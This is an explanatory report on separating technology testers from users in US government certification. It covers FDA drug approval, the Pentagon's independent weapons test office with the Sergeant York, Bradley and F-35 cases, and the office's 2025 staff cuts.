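# Separating the tester from the user in government technology certification

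## What does separating the tester from the user mean, and why do it?

Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has required the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. The NSA also uses such models. It is trying out Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

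Separating the tester from the user means giving testing and use to different bodies, so that whoever measures a product's performance, or decides whether it passes, gains nothing from putting it into service. An agency that wants a new weapon, cipher or drug has to know whether it works, but the people best placed to find out are often the people who want it most. The US government separates the two roles in quite different ways for weapons, encryption and medicines.

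### Five roles

The *developer* is the company or office that builds a technology. The *tester* measures what the technology does and reports the result. The *standard-setter* writes the requirement or threshold the result must meet, and the *certifier* decides, based on the test results, whether the technology meets it. The tester and certifier are often the same body. The *user* is the agency that deploys the technology and benefits from it.

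A new blood pressure drug involves all five roles. A pharmaceutical company develops it. Doctors at hospitals and clinics test it on volunteers, usually in trials that the company designs and pays for, so in medicine the tester generally works for the developer. Congress set the basic standard, that a drug be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what evidence is enough to meet it. The FDA is also the certifier, and its reviewers examine the trial data and approve or reject the drug. The users are the doctors who prescribe it, the patients who take it and, within government, Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals.

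The important separation in this system is between the certifier and those who sell or use the product. The FDA neither sells drugs nor treats patients with them. It still faces conflicting demands. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) points out that Congress has told it both to keep unsafe or useless drugs off the market, which takes caution, and to get good ones to patients quickly. Separation removes one particular conflict, which arises when the certifier wants the product for itself.

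### Six features of independence

American lawyers usually sort agencies into "executive" ones, which sit inside cabinet departments, and "independent" ones. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (And Executive Agencies)*, Datla and Revesz surveyed agencies for several signs of independence: protection from removal, a multi-member board, partisan balance, control of the budget and of communication with Congress, and authority to litigate and to adjudicate. *Structuring Regulators* (2015), Carrigan and Poole's review of research on how governments design regulators, notes that none of these appeared in every agency that people call independent, not even the rule that the president may fire the head only for good cause. Datla and Revesz would therefore place agencies along a continuum, as they argue briefly in *The False Dichotomy of Agency Independence* (2014).

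For a body that tests technology, powers in court matter less than they do in the list above, and what the tester is allowed to see and publish matters much more. Six features cover most of what is important.

The *line of command* determines who can give the tester orders and who settles disagreements between tester and user. A test office inside the user's own agency shares a boss with the people who want the product. If the office moves to another agency in the same department, they still share a boss, but one a level or two higher. The FDA is outside the Defense Department, so the only boss it shares with the Pentagon is the president.

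Lawyers have written most about *appointment and removal*. Congress can give an agency's head a fixed term, bar the president from firing the head without good cause, or replace the single head with a board that has members from both parties. But the legal text can be a poor guide to what happens. One study that Carrigan and Poole review found that, in developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors was a better measure of a bank's independence than any clause in its statute. In the United States, *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (Jones, Lindley and Smith, 2025) describes a wave of forced removals at the start of President Trump's second term, some of which clearly violated statutory limits. The Supreme Court had already found some such limits unconstitutional.

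*Budget and staff* is a separate feature because even an agency whose head nobody can fire needs money. Carrigan and Poole report that many scholars rank self-funding above protection from removal, since whoever approves an agency's budget can use it to influence or weaken the agency. The FDA gets part of its money from fees that drug companies pay for reviews. Such fees may make an agency dependent on the industry instead, although Carrigan and Poole found little evidence on whether agencies funded by an industry's fees come to serve that industry. If a tester's engineers come from the user's program offices and hope to go back, they have reason to be lenient. The legal scholar Rachel Barkow accordingly counts limits on movement between agencies among the things that insulate an agency from politics.

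A separate tester also needs *access to data*. The developer and the user hold the failure logs, the design documents and usually the product itself, so a tester who has to ask for them depends on the people under examination. The FDA can refuse approval to a company that withholds its trial results. A tester without that power needs a legal right to the data or a user willing to share it.

The *right to publish* determines whether anyone outside the executive branch learns what the tester found. Federal agencies often clear what they tell Congress through the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's executive office, so the president has a say in it. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* collects the laws Congress has used to exclude the president from this process and calls them "independent-reporting requirements". A tester without a secure right to publish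 can be told to stop publishing. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It does not use the models for espionage, so it has no stake in them as a user, but if the reports were right, that separation did not protect its publications.

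The last feature is the *power to block*. Biber contrasts the "agency as lobbyist", whose comments another agency may ignore, with the "agency as regulator", whose ruling can stop the other agency from acting. His best example of a regulator is the US Fish and Wildlife Service. Other agencies must consult it before they do anything that might harm an endangered species, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. Lawsuits over the spotted owl helped cause a large drop in logging in the national forests, which the Forest Service had long managed with timber as the priority. In other disputes, the Fish and Wildlife Service has given in to political pressure. Biber credits the difference largely to the lawsuits, which outsiders could bring regardless of what the agency's superiors wanted. A formal power to block therefore has little effect unless someone is willing to use it.

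A body can have some of these features without the others. The president can fire the FDA's commissioner at will, and the agency is part of a cabinet department, yet no company may sell a new drug without its approval. The Pentagon's weapons test office, which Congress created in 1983, reports its findings to Congress but cannot veto a purchase. Carrigan and Poole describe research suggesting that an agency with weak legal protection can still act independently when overruling it would require agreement among many politicians with different aims.

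### The case for separation

Biber draws on the economics of delegation to explain why agencies neglect some of their goals. A principal (say, Congress) assigns tasks to an agent (an agency) whose work it can only partly observe. Two tasks are complements if effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. An agent judged on its results will neglect a task that makes its other tasks harder. It will also neglect a task whose results are hard to measure, because extra effort there does little to improve how it is judged. It will most neglect a task with both properties. This can happen even if the agency is neither lazy nor corrupt and wants the same things as Congress, because Congress cannot be sure of the agency's aims and so rewards what it can measure.

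When an agency tests its own equipment, thorough testing conflicts with on-time delivery, because each defect the testers find pushes the delivery date back. Thoroughness is also harder to measure. Anyone can see whether a system arrived on schedule, but it is nearly impossible to tell whether the testers looked hard enough for defects until something breaks. If a separate body with no delivery date does the testing, thorough testing becomes its main mission, and it can hire and train staff for that purpose.

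Some statistical evidence supports the general argument. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) reports that US federal agencies with more programs perform worse, largely because they more often have to take conflicting stances toward the same target. When an agency had to both support and restrain the same target, its staff were less certain of its priorities, which helped explain the poor results. A user that tests a product it has ordered is in roughly the same position. But the study covers government programs in general, so it applies to testers only by analogy.

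Officials inside an agency face personal pressure to approve a system. A program manager advances by delivering it and may well have moved to another post by the time it fails. A colleague who delays it with a bad test report is blamed at once and gets credit years later, if at all. Sunk costs add to the pressure. Money already spent can't be recovered by putting the system into service, so it should not affect the decision. But if the system is cancelled, the officials who spent the money have to explain it as waste, whereas an outside tester, who never asked for the money, does not.

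Failure is also easier to hide when the organization that has the bad results also has reasons to suppress them. Classification rules, which exist for good reason, keep outsiders from checking the results for weapons and intelligence tools. A second agency gives Congress another source of information. Biber adds that an agency without the conflicting mission may develop better ways to measure the neglected goal, since it has no reason to avoid knowing the results.

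Economists give another reason for separation, which is the risk that a regulator colludes with the firm it oversees. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, model regulators who serve their own interests rather than the public's. A single regulator with every task and every means of monitoring has a lot of discretion, which it can use to favor the firm in return for bribes. Splitting the tasks and monitoring among several regulators gives each less discretion, and competition among them makes it easier for the government to write rules that deter collusion. The result depends on the assumption that regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances.

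This model does not assume that anyone is honest, so it is a stronger argument for separation than the hope that outsiders will be more honest. But the corrupting party in the model is a regulated company. The argument applies to a government user only if the user can offer the tester something of value, such as a budget line or a next job. Users often can offer such things when they share a superior or a career ladder with the tester.

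### What separation costs

The people who know most about a technology tend to work for its user. Someone who breaks into foreign networks will know better than an outsider what a hacking tool can do. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, made a version of this argument to a House committee in March 2010, when critics wanted to take bank supervision away from the Fed. He said that supervision and central banking each made the Fed better at the other. He was defending his own agency's powers, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) sets it out in a formal model. Two competing missions blur an agency's priorities and harm its work, but one agency can still do better than two if the underlying tasks need coordination. In the model, coordination matters most when the blurring does the most damage, so the severity of the conflict is a poor basis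 for deciding whether to split the agency.

Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds a similarly mixed result for a government that cannot fully commit to its promises. Having two regulators instead of one reduces the profit a firm makes from knowing more than its regulators, but the economy also allocates resources less efficiently.

The history of the Minerals Management Service, a bureau of the US Interior Department, illustrates several of these drawbacks. Before it existed, two agencies divided the work of promoting offshore oil drilling, regulating it and collecting the revenue. Carrigan and Poole recount that official reviews found duplication, delay and turf disputes, and that critics blamed poor coordination for the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a year. The government then combined the jobs in one bureau. After the Deepwater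 Horizon oil spill of 2010, popular opinion held that collecting money from the industry had made the bureau a soft regulator, and the department broke it up. Carrigan's later research cast doubt on that explanation, because the revenue staff and the safety staff had worked under separate directors and had little to do with each other. Separation had been expensive, and combining the jobs may not have caused the disaster, but the conflict of interest still lost the bureau the public's trust, which a certifier needs to be useful.

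An agency can try to get the benefits of both designs by dividing the two jobs internally, with separate reporting lines, separate buildings, staff from different professions, and even computer systems that do not share data. Carrigan and Poole warn that such divisions reduce the information sharing that was the reason for combining the jobs. The divisions also leave both jobs under the same boss.

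Approval tends to take longer when more bodies can refuse it. Biber retells political scientist Robert Kagan's case study of the Port of Oakland in California, which wanted to dredge San Francisco Bay so that it could expand. Several years of environmental reviews, lawsuits and disputes among agencies failed to settle whether it could go ahead. Kagan put much of the blame on the permitting agencies, each of which had a veto and a single narrow goal. A separate tester also costs money, because it needs its own laboratories, test ranges and specialists. Some scholars still defend a degree of overlap as insurance in case either agency fails.

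Finally, an outside tester whose reputation rests on finding faults has an incentive to be too strict. A defective product that it passes gets far more attention than a good one that it holds up for three years, and the people who would have benefited from the good one may never know. Biber lists this risk among the drawbacks of outside monitors, who may come to overemphasize the goal that the first agency neglected.

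### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that a working system is worth 1 and that a defective one, once in service, costs 4. If *p* is the chance of a defect, fielding the system has an expected value of

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below 0.2. Leaving the system on the shelf is worth 0.

If the user decides, and bears only 1 of the 4 units of loss from a defect while other agencies and the public bear the rest, its own expected value is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. It therefore fields any system with a chance of defect up to 0.5. At a chance of 0.35, the user expects to gain 0.30, while everyone taken together expects to lose 0.75. The user has the right probability but counts only its own share of the loss. A certifier who counted the whole loss would refuse the system and avoid the expected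 loss of 0.75.

In general, someone who counts a gain of *B* from a working system and a loss of *L* from a defective one will field a system when *p*, the probability that it is defective, is below *B* / (*B* + *L*). The same formula applies to a tester who gets plenty of blame for a defective system (a large *L*) and little credit for a working one (a small *B*).

| Who decides | Gain counted | Loss counted | Fields below a defect chance of |
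|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every gain and loss | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| A user who bears a quarter of the loss | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A tester who gets a quarter of the credit and all the blame | 0.25 | 4 | 0.06 |

The tester in the last row would turn down a system with a 0.10 chance of defect, which is worth 0.50 to everyone together.

Bad data can do as much harm as bad incentives. Suppose the user's engineers, after a year of working with a system, correctly put the chance of a defect at 0.05, so fielding it is worth 0.75. An outside tester uses the proper threshold of 0.2 but has watched only a few trials and seen none of the maintenance records. The tester estimates the chance of a defect at 0.30 and rejects the system. This mistake loses 0.75, the same amount the refusal saved in the earlier case.

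Whether separation is worthwhile then depends on how often each situation comes up. Of 100 systems, for example, 20 might be doubtful, each with a 0.35 chance of defect, and 80 sound, each with a 0.05 chance. Without an outside tester, the user fields them all. A tester who stops all 20 doubtful systems saves 15. If thin data also lead the tester to reject a quarter of the sound ones, those 20 rejections lose 15, and if separate staff and facilities cost another 5, the country ends up 5 worse off than if the user had judged its own purchases. With these numbers, separation does more good than harm only if the tester rejects fewer than about one in six sound systems. If Congress then gives the tester a right to the maintenance records, and wrong rejections fall to one in eight, the tester still saves 15 but loses only 7.5 on sound systems and 5 on overhead, for a net gain of 2.5.

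## How does the Pentagon's independent weapons tester work?

Congress has given the Pentagon's weapons tester the kind of right to data that decided the outcome in the example above. The tester is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), called the weapons test office here. Its small staff works for the Secretary of Defense, not for the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps. The services buy the weapons, use them and run the tests. The weapons test office approves the test plans, watches the tests, does its own analysis of the results and reports to the Secretary and Congress.

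In operational testing, ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use a weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Developmental testing mostly comes earlier and checks whether the weapon meets its technical specifications. The office may advise on developmental testing but is not responsible for it. A weapon can do well in one kind of test and badly in the other, as the Army discovered in 1985.

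### Why Congress created the office

In the early 1970s, when Congress was worried that weapons performed worse than promised, several studies recommended an independent test office at the level of the Secretary of Defense. By 1983 the services had test organizations separate from the offices that managed each weapon, but the services could ignore what their testers found. Conahan (1983) gave a Senate committee examples in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, testimony on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 1982 the Navy's operational testers found that the F/A-18 lacked range as an attack aircraft and recommended against approving it for service. That December the Navy recommended full production anyway, because it believed it had fixed the problems or soon would. The Pentagon approved production of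 a multibillion-dollar avionics system for the B-52 bomber in July 1979, eleven months before operational testing began. The testers then had only a few of the simulators they needed to imitate enemy equipment, and the test manager told GAO that he could not satisfy himself that the system would work.

Congress often did not learn about poor test results. The Pentagon summarized test results for Congress in short documents called Congressional Data Sheets, and GAO found several shortcomings in the 14 it checked. The sheet on the Bradley fighting vehicle left out its armor deficiencies and its lack of room for troops. The sheet on the Sergeant York air-defense gun left out its susceptibility to electronic noise, which the Army's own testers had identified.

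The committee was considering a bill to create a civilian Director with authority over operational testing. Conahan supported the bill's aims but called a new office only "one way to accomplish the job". Another was to have the services' testers report directly to the Secretary of Defense, and perhaps to Congress. The Defense Department saw less need for change. When GAO sent it a draft report on the shortage of test equipment, the department replied that its existing policies addressed the problems.

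Senator William Roth, the committee's chairman, argued that people inside the Pentagon wanted to rush into production just as contractors did, because their reputations were at stake. In his opening statement, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), he granted that speed had many benefits "as long as we have an independent check". Congress passed the law that September, and it took effect on November 1, 1983. In the Senate speech *Operational Test and Evaluation*, Pryor (1995), who helped write the law, compared the old system to "students grading their own exams".

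### The Sergeant York

The Sergeant York consisted of two radar-directed 40-millimeter guns on a tank chassis, meant to protect Army units near the front from helicopters and attack aircraft. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army wanted 614 of them for about $4 billion and planned to have the gun in service six and a half years after starting the program in 1977. To save time, the Army planned to use proven parts, leave the contractors largely alone and put off much of the testing until production had begun. In May 1981 it signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that fixed the prices of three annual batches. The Army had to order each batch by a set date to keep its price, whether or not the gun had passed any test, so officials were under pressure to order on time.

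One early test called for firing 15,000 rounds and driving 4,000 miles. The Army fired about 3,600 rounds before it ran out of time, and drove less than 300 miles because subsystems kept failing. Connor (1984), another GAO official, told the Senate that the data sheet for Congress noted only that the Army had conducted fewer events than planned.

By 1984 some of the Secretary of Defense's staff doubted that the Sergeant York gun would work in combat. A five-day test of three guns that July was inconclusive, and Secretary Caspar Weinberger put off further purchases until the Army had run a more realistic test. The Army ran it from April to June 1985, completing 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. In each trial, a force under simulated air attack was defended by either Sergeant Yorks or Vulcans, the guns they were meant to replace. The Army had decided in advance that the Sergeant York would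 count as effective if the force's losses to air attack were 27 to 36 percent lower than with the Vulcan.

Four groups then evaluated the results. The Army's experimentation center questioned this standard because conditions varied so much among the trials. It gave more weight to the 1,200 or more opportunities a Sergeant York had to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency kept the standard, excluded the trials in which it judged the aircraft posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had passed. But it also found that the gun was available for use no more than 64 percent of the time, against a requirement of 90 percent. It put the figure at 33 percent after allowing for supply and administrative delays. The third evaluation, by the office of the Secretary of the Army, became the Army's official position. It rated the gun significantly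 better than the Vulcan, without the earlier evaluators' caveats about the standard.

The weapons test office reviewed the same data and found that the gun improved on the Vulcan but did not adequately protect the force. Helicopters could stay beyond the gun's range and fire on the troops it was defending. The gun also spent too much time under repair. Weinberger accepted this evaluation and canceled the program on August 27, 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns. Time reported that the Pentagon had already paid $1.8 billion.

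Ford's guns had met or exceeded 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army tested that winter and spring. Only a simulated battle showed that the gun could not do its job. From the specifications alone, a buyer would have concluded that it had some faults left to fix.

The case is weaker evidence for independence, since the Army's experimentation center had also judged the gun ineffective. But the Army's official position did not reflect that judgment, and without the weapons test office, Weinberger might have had only the official position to go on. The Defense Department disputed this account, telling GAO that the center's report was never meant to be final and that the last Army evaluation had more and better data behind it. Weinberger also had other reasons to cancel the gun. Congress was pressing him to cut marginal programs and had made the gun's funding conditional on his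 certifying that it met its contract specifications.

### The Bradley

The dispute over the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry into battle, was about whether the people inside would survive a hit. James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Secretary of Defense's staff, pushed for more realistic tests, in which testers would fire real weapons at real Bradleys. *Congressional watchdog confirms weapon testing benefits*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), calls the results "disastrous" and credits them with forcing the Army to improve the vehicle's armor and fire protection. POGO is an advocacy group that campaigns for independent testing, but GAO had already pointed to the Bradley's armor deficiencies in 1983.

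Congress began requiring live-fire tests in 1986 but gave the weapons test office the duty of monitoring them only in 1994, according to the law's amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. These tests involve shooting at a system to see how well it and its crew hold up. POGO's *Fact Sheet* gives 1986 as the year Congress strengthened the office's law to include live-fire testing.

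### What the law provides

Section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code creates the position of Director, and section 4171 governs the tests. Congress amended section 139 in December 2025, after the Secretary of Defense cut the office's staff by more than half. The powers described here predate that amendment.

The president appoints the Director from civilian life, and the Senate must confirm the choice. Section 139, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the president to choose "without regard to political affiliation" and solely on fitness for the job. The president may remove the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The Director is independent of the under secretaries in charge of buying weapons and can take concerns straight to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary without anyone's approval.

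The law once required the Director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense "personally". Congress removed that requirement in 1993 and a year later added permission for the Director to communicate with the Secretary directly. The law no longer guarantees that the Secretary is the Director's immediate boss.

The Director can see any Defense Department records the job requires and can send observers to any operational test. The Director must send an annual report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, by January 31. The services may comment on a draft, but the Director sets the deadline for comments and can publish without them. If the report is classified, the Director must also give Congress an unclassified version. In 2022 Congress extended this rule to reports marked "controlled unclassified", a label that restricts who may see a document without classifying it.

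Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets the rules for testing each major weapon. Before testing starts, the Director must approve the plan and its funding in writing, and decides how many copies of the weapon the service must buy for the test. The program pays for the test out of its own budget. The manufacturer's employees may do only jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance that the military plans to leave to them. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

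Afterward the Director writes a report giving an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. An effective weapon accomplishes its mission, and a suitable one is reliable enough, and easy enough to maintain, for troops to depend on. Congress gets the report in "precisely the same form" as the Secretary does, along with any comments the Secretary attaches.

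A new weapon normally starts in low-rate initial production, or small early batches. The Pentagon may not begin full-rate production until the service has completed the tests and the defense committees in Congress have the Director's report. A companion provision of the U.S. Code, section 4172, applies a similar rule to live-fire testing.

The Director has no veto. The law requires only an opinion "as to whether" the weapon is effective, although GAO's 1986 report summarized it as if the Director had to confirm that the weapon was effective. A negative report therefore meets the requirement, and the Pentagon can still order hundreds of the weapon after receiving one. It can also send a weapon to troops before the report exists, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable.

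The Director can refuse to approve a test plan, which delays the test and therefore full-rate production. Refusals are rare. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reports 14 between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, compared with 245 approvals of master plans and 375 of operational test plans. In one of the 14, the program had sent in an old version by mistake.

The Navy's P-8A, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines, shows what the Director can do with these powers. The Director advised the Navy to consider postponing the operational test because of known defects, but the Navy went ahead and finished it in 2013. About a month before the test began, the Navy had also put off testing the aircraft's wide-area search for submarines because it was waiting for a better sensor system. The Director could not prevent that, but reported that the aircraft could not carry out its full range of submarine-hunting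 missions. The Director also told the Navy that the report it needed for full-rate production would have to wait for an acceptable plan to test wide-area search in the next version. The two sides eventually agreed on a plan, and GAO found that the dispute did not affect the production decision.

The Director's refusal to approve a plan has less effect earlier in a program. In March 2014, a Marine Corps radar was cleared for low-rate production although the Director had not approved its master plan and had doubts about its reliability. A panel the Navy appointed soon afterward found similar problems.

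### From test plan to report: the F-35

The F-35 fighter, which the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all fly, took more than a decade to get through this process. In early 2012 the Director warned that the military's test ranges could not imitate the air defenses the aircraft would face. The F-35 program's managers agreed that they should test against current threats but did not want to pay for new ranges. A study for the Secretary of Defense's office supported the Director. That September the Secretary provided about $491 million from outside the F-35 budget, partly to buy 22 emitters that mimic enemy radar signals.

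In the January 2014 annual report, the Director told Congress that the F-35 had cracked during testing and was not ready for combat, according to *Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014). The Director also complained that officials were approving weapons for operational testing before the weapons were ready, which made problems more expensive to fix. By that August, the office listed the F-35 as up to six years late for initial service.

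The formal operational test began in December 2018 and ended in September 2023 with a series of simulated missions. The law allows simulation as long as it is not the only evidence. The Director reported in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the next month. By then the manufacturer had delivered more than 900 aircraft, all officially counted as low-rate production. The Pentagon had followed the rule, but it did little to limit how many F-35s the Pentagon bought before the Director reported. The Director had more effect earlier, by getting money for better test ranges and telling Congress about defects every year.

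### Attacking the military's own networks

The office also assesses how well the military can withstand hacking. In its Cyber Assessment Program, teams of authorized hackers, called red teams, imitate an enemy and attack military networks to find out how far an intruder could get and whether the defenders would notice. A note in the U.S. Code also lists cyber attacks among the threats that a full test of a weapon's survivability covers.

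The production rule gives the office no leverage over a network already in use, because nobody is waiting for permission to build it. The office has to rely on its access and its reports. The public reports can't be very specific, since a detailed account of a successful attack would help real attackers. Members of Congress can see more in the classified versions, and they valued the program enough to restrict, until September 30, 2027, the Secretary's power to shrink it.

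### Does independent testing cause delay?

Critics have long complained that the office delays weapons and makes them more expensive. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that it promoted unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail in reports, limited the services' discretion over testing and kept contractors out of tests where the services needed them. The next year the Defense Department asked Congress to reduce the office's authority. GAO opposed the request because it addressed "perceived rather than documented problems", and Congress did not grant it. In 1995 a House committee recommended repealing section 139. The Senate voted unanimously to support the office, and the section survived, though Pryor was still warning in December that House and Senate negotiators might agree to the repeal.

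In 2011, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, Ashton Carter, had a team look into further complaints. He and the Director, J. Michael Gilmore, signed a joint memo that June. According to *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011), the team found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or time. The memo also covered 40 programs with significant delays. Problems that testing uncovered had delayed 37 of them. According to ExecutiveGov, testing itself had delayed seven and was never the principal cause.

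The weapons test office then studied larger groups of programs. Gilmore's *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (December 2011) covered 67 programs, and DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covered 115, each at least six months late. Many programs were delayed for several reasons, so one program can appear in both of the last two columns.

| Study | Delayed programs examined | Delayed by defects found in testing | Delayed by problems in running the tests |
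|---|---|---|---|
| Joint memo, June 2011 | 40 | 37 (93%) | 7 (18%) |
| Test office, December 2011 | 67 | 56 (84%) | 8 (12%) |
| Test office, August 2014 | 115 | 87 (76%) | 26 (23%) |

Problems in running the tests, such as a shortage of targets, ships or test ranges, were most common in the Navy, where they affected 16 of 43 programs. Sorting the causes of delay took some judgment. In 2011 Gilmore named one program delayed by testing alone, an Army command system whose test unit had been sent overseas. In the 2014 study, that program's delay had a second cause, and no program was delayed by testing alone.

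Of the 115 programs in the 2014 study, 17 had defects that only operational testing revealed. Without that testing, the services might have discovered the defects in combat.

Operational testing also costs little compared with the weapons. Gilmore found that it added an average of 0.65 percent to the total cost of 78 recent programs, and more than 1.5 percent in only seven. The cost may still be a burden for program managers, because it comes due near the end of development, when they have little money left to reallocate.

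The office had an interest in these results. Inside Defense noted that the 2014 study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. More seriously, if testers demand more than combat requires and a weapon fails, the study attributes the delay to a defect in the weapon, so the overcautious tester in the earlier example would look blameless. The studies also left out programs that ran on time, so they can't show whether lighter testing would have made the late ones faster.

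GAO's 2015 review avoids some of these problems, since GAO works for Congress and had no stake in the office's reputation. GAO also looked at whether the testers were asking for too much. The office oversaw 454 programs in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, and the services told GAO that 42 of them, or about 9 percent, had had significant disputes with it. GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes and found that the office had "valid and substantive" concerns in all of them. Most of the disputes ended, or seemed likely to end, in the office's favor, with little effect on cost or schedule.

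Three disputes had larger consequences. One concerned the F-35's test ranges. In another, the Director wanted the Navy to test a new destroyer's defenses by firing missiles at an unmanned ship carrying the same equipment, because nobody could safely fire them at a ship with a crew. The estimated cost was $320 million to $470 million, although the office thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. The third concerned the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. The Navy had agreed in 2007 to set off explosives underwater near the ship to see what broke, then decided in 2011 to wait for the next carrier. GAO estimated that the trial could delay the *Ford*'s deployment by one to six months. The Navy ran it in 2021, before the ship first deployed.

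The smaller disputes show what the services meant by excessive testing. For a vehicle that lays bridges for tanks, the Army proposed to lay and retrieve the bridge 36 times. The Director's statisticians calculated that it would take at least 65 to show whether the system was effective, and the Army agreed to 66. A new combat helmet cost about $2 million more than planned and was a year late. Marine Corps officials partly blamed the Director's new test standards, but the helmet had also failed a test after the manufacturer changed how it was made.

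GAO relied on the services to identify the significant disputes, and what counted as significant was a matter of opinion. It also chose its ten cases for their seriousness, so they do not show how often the office was right overall. But the services had a strong incentive to name cases where the office had been unreasonable, and GAO found none among the ten where the Director's concern was baseless.

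Too little testing can also cause delay. The Army limited early testing of the Sergeant York to save time, so it had little evidence to offer when it asked for production money for 1981. This contributed to the loss of the first year's purchase and delayed the production decision by 18 months. When Weinberger canceled the gun, the Army expected it to enter service in 1987, about three and a half years behind the original schedule.

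## What happened to the weapons tester after the 2025 cuts?

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the weapons test office's staff by signing a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The memo limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, only one of whom could belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career government managers. Hegseth could make these cuts without an act of Congress, which would have been needed to repeal the office's law, as a House committee recommended in 1995.

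Hegseth immediately put the office's senior leaders on leave and gave the department a week to send layoff notices to every civilian without one of the 30 posts. Contracting officers had the same week to end all contractor support. After 60 days, the office could ask to restore some of that support, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

Hegseth also appointed Carroll Quade to perform the Director's duties. Quade had been the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, so he came from one of the services whose weapons DOT&E assesses, although his job there was testing. He was still in charge when DOT&E issued its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March 2026, more than a month after the legal deadline. The law calls for a Senate-confirmed Director, and the office did not have one for at least nine months.

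### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found functions in the office that were redundant or went beyond what the law required, and that they slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He did not name the functions or any weapon they had delayed. Quade later told Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had been involved in the review. In an August 2026 letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, also a Democrat, were still asking Hegseth for the studies behind his decision (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

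They also asked who had produced the memo's estimate that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Even if the estimate is right, the saving is less than 0.04 percent of the $839 billion in defense spending that Congress was approving for 2026 (Capaccio, *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*).

The more serious argument for the cuts was speed. In a speech that November, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was willing to let more programs go wrong if troops got new weapons sooner. That can be a good trade, since a flawed weapon this year may be more useful than a sound one in five years. Supporters of the cuts added that the services already do most of the testing. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025),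 supporters inside the department thought the services' own testers could catch problems sooner with modern digital tools, and that the office could still step in on selected programs.

The trade makes sense only if testing was causing much of the delay, but earlier studies by GAO and the test office mostly attributed the delays to defects in the weapons. A defect that testers miss also becomes an operational risk, because troops then find it in combat. GAO had suggested saving time by involving testers early. Its December 2025 report, which Warren and Norcross cite, found that Pentagon policies for the main types of weapons program largely left out this practice. By August 2026, the Pentagon had addressed none of the report's 13 recommendations.

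Former test officials told Defense-Aerospace that independence matters most when schedules tighten and production money is at stake, because the pressure to waive trials peaks then. A former Trump administration official doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law requires of the office. Winslow Wheeler, who worked on budgets for GAO and for senators of both parties, also opposed the cuts. But he told Responsible Statecraft, for *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, that the office's annual reports had already lost most of the candor they had under Gilmore, which would mean some of the decline predates Hegseth.

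Some critics suspect that the Pentagon wanted less scrutiny of Golden Dome, its planned missile defense system. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, said he found it "suspicious" that the cuts came before a request for a huge increase in military spending. He offered only the timing as evidence, and it fits the Pentagon's stated wish for speed just as well.

### What GAO found

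The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review the reorganization. For *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO auditors spent January to June 2026 comparing staffing records from before and after the memo and interviewing officials from the test office, the Deputy Secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service. An appendix to the report gives the number of civilian posts the office was allowed to fill at three dates. The totals in the last row are sums of GAO's figures.

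| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
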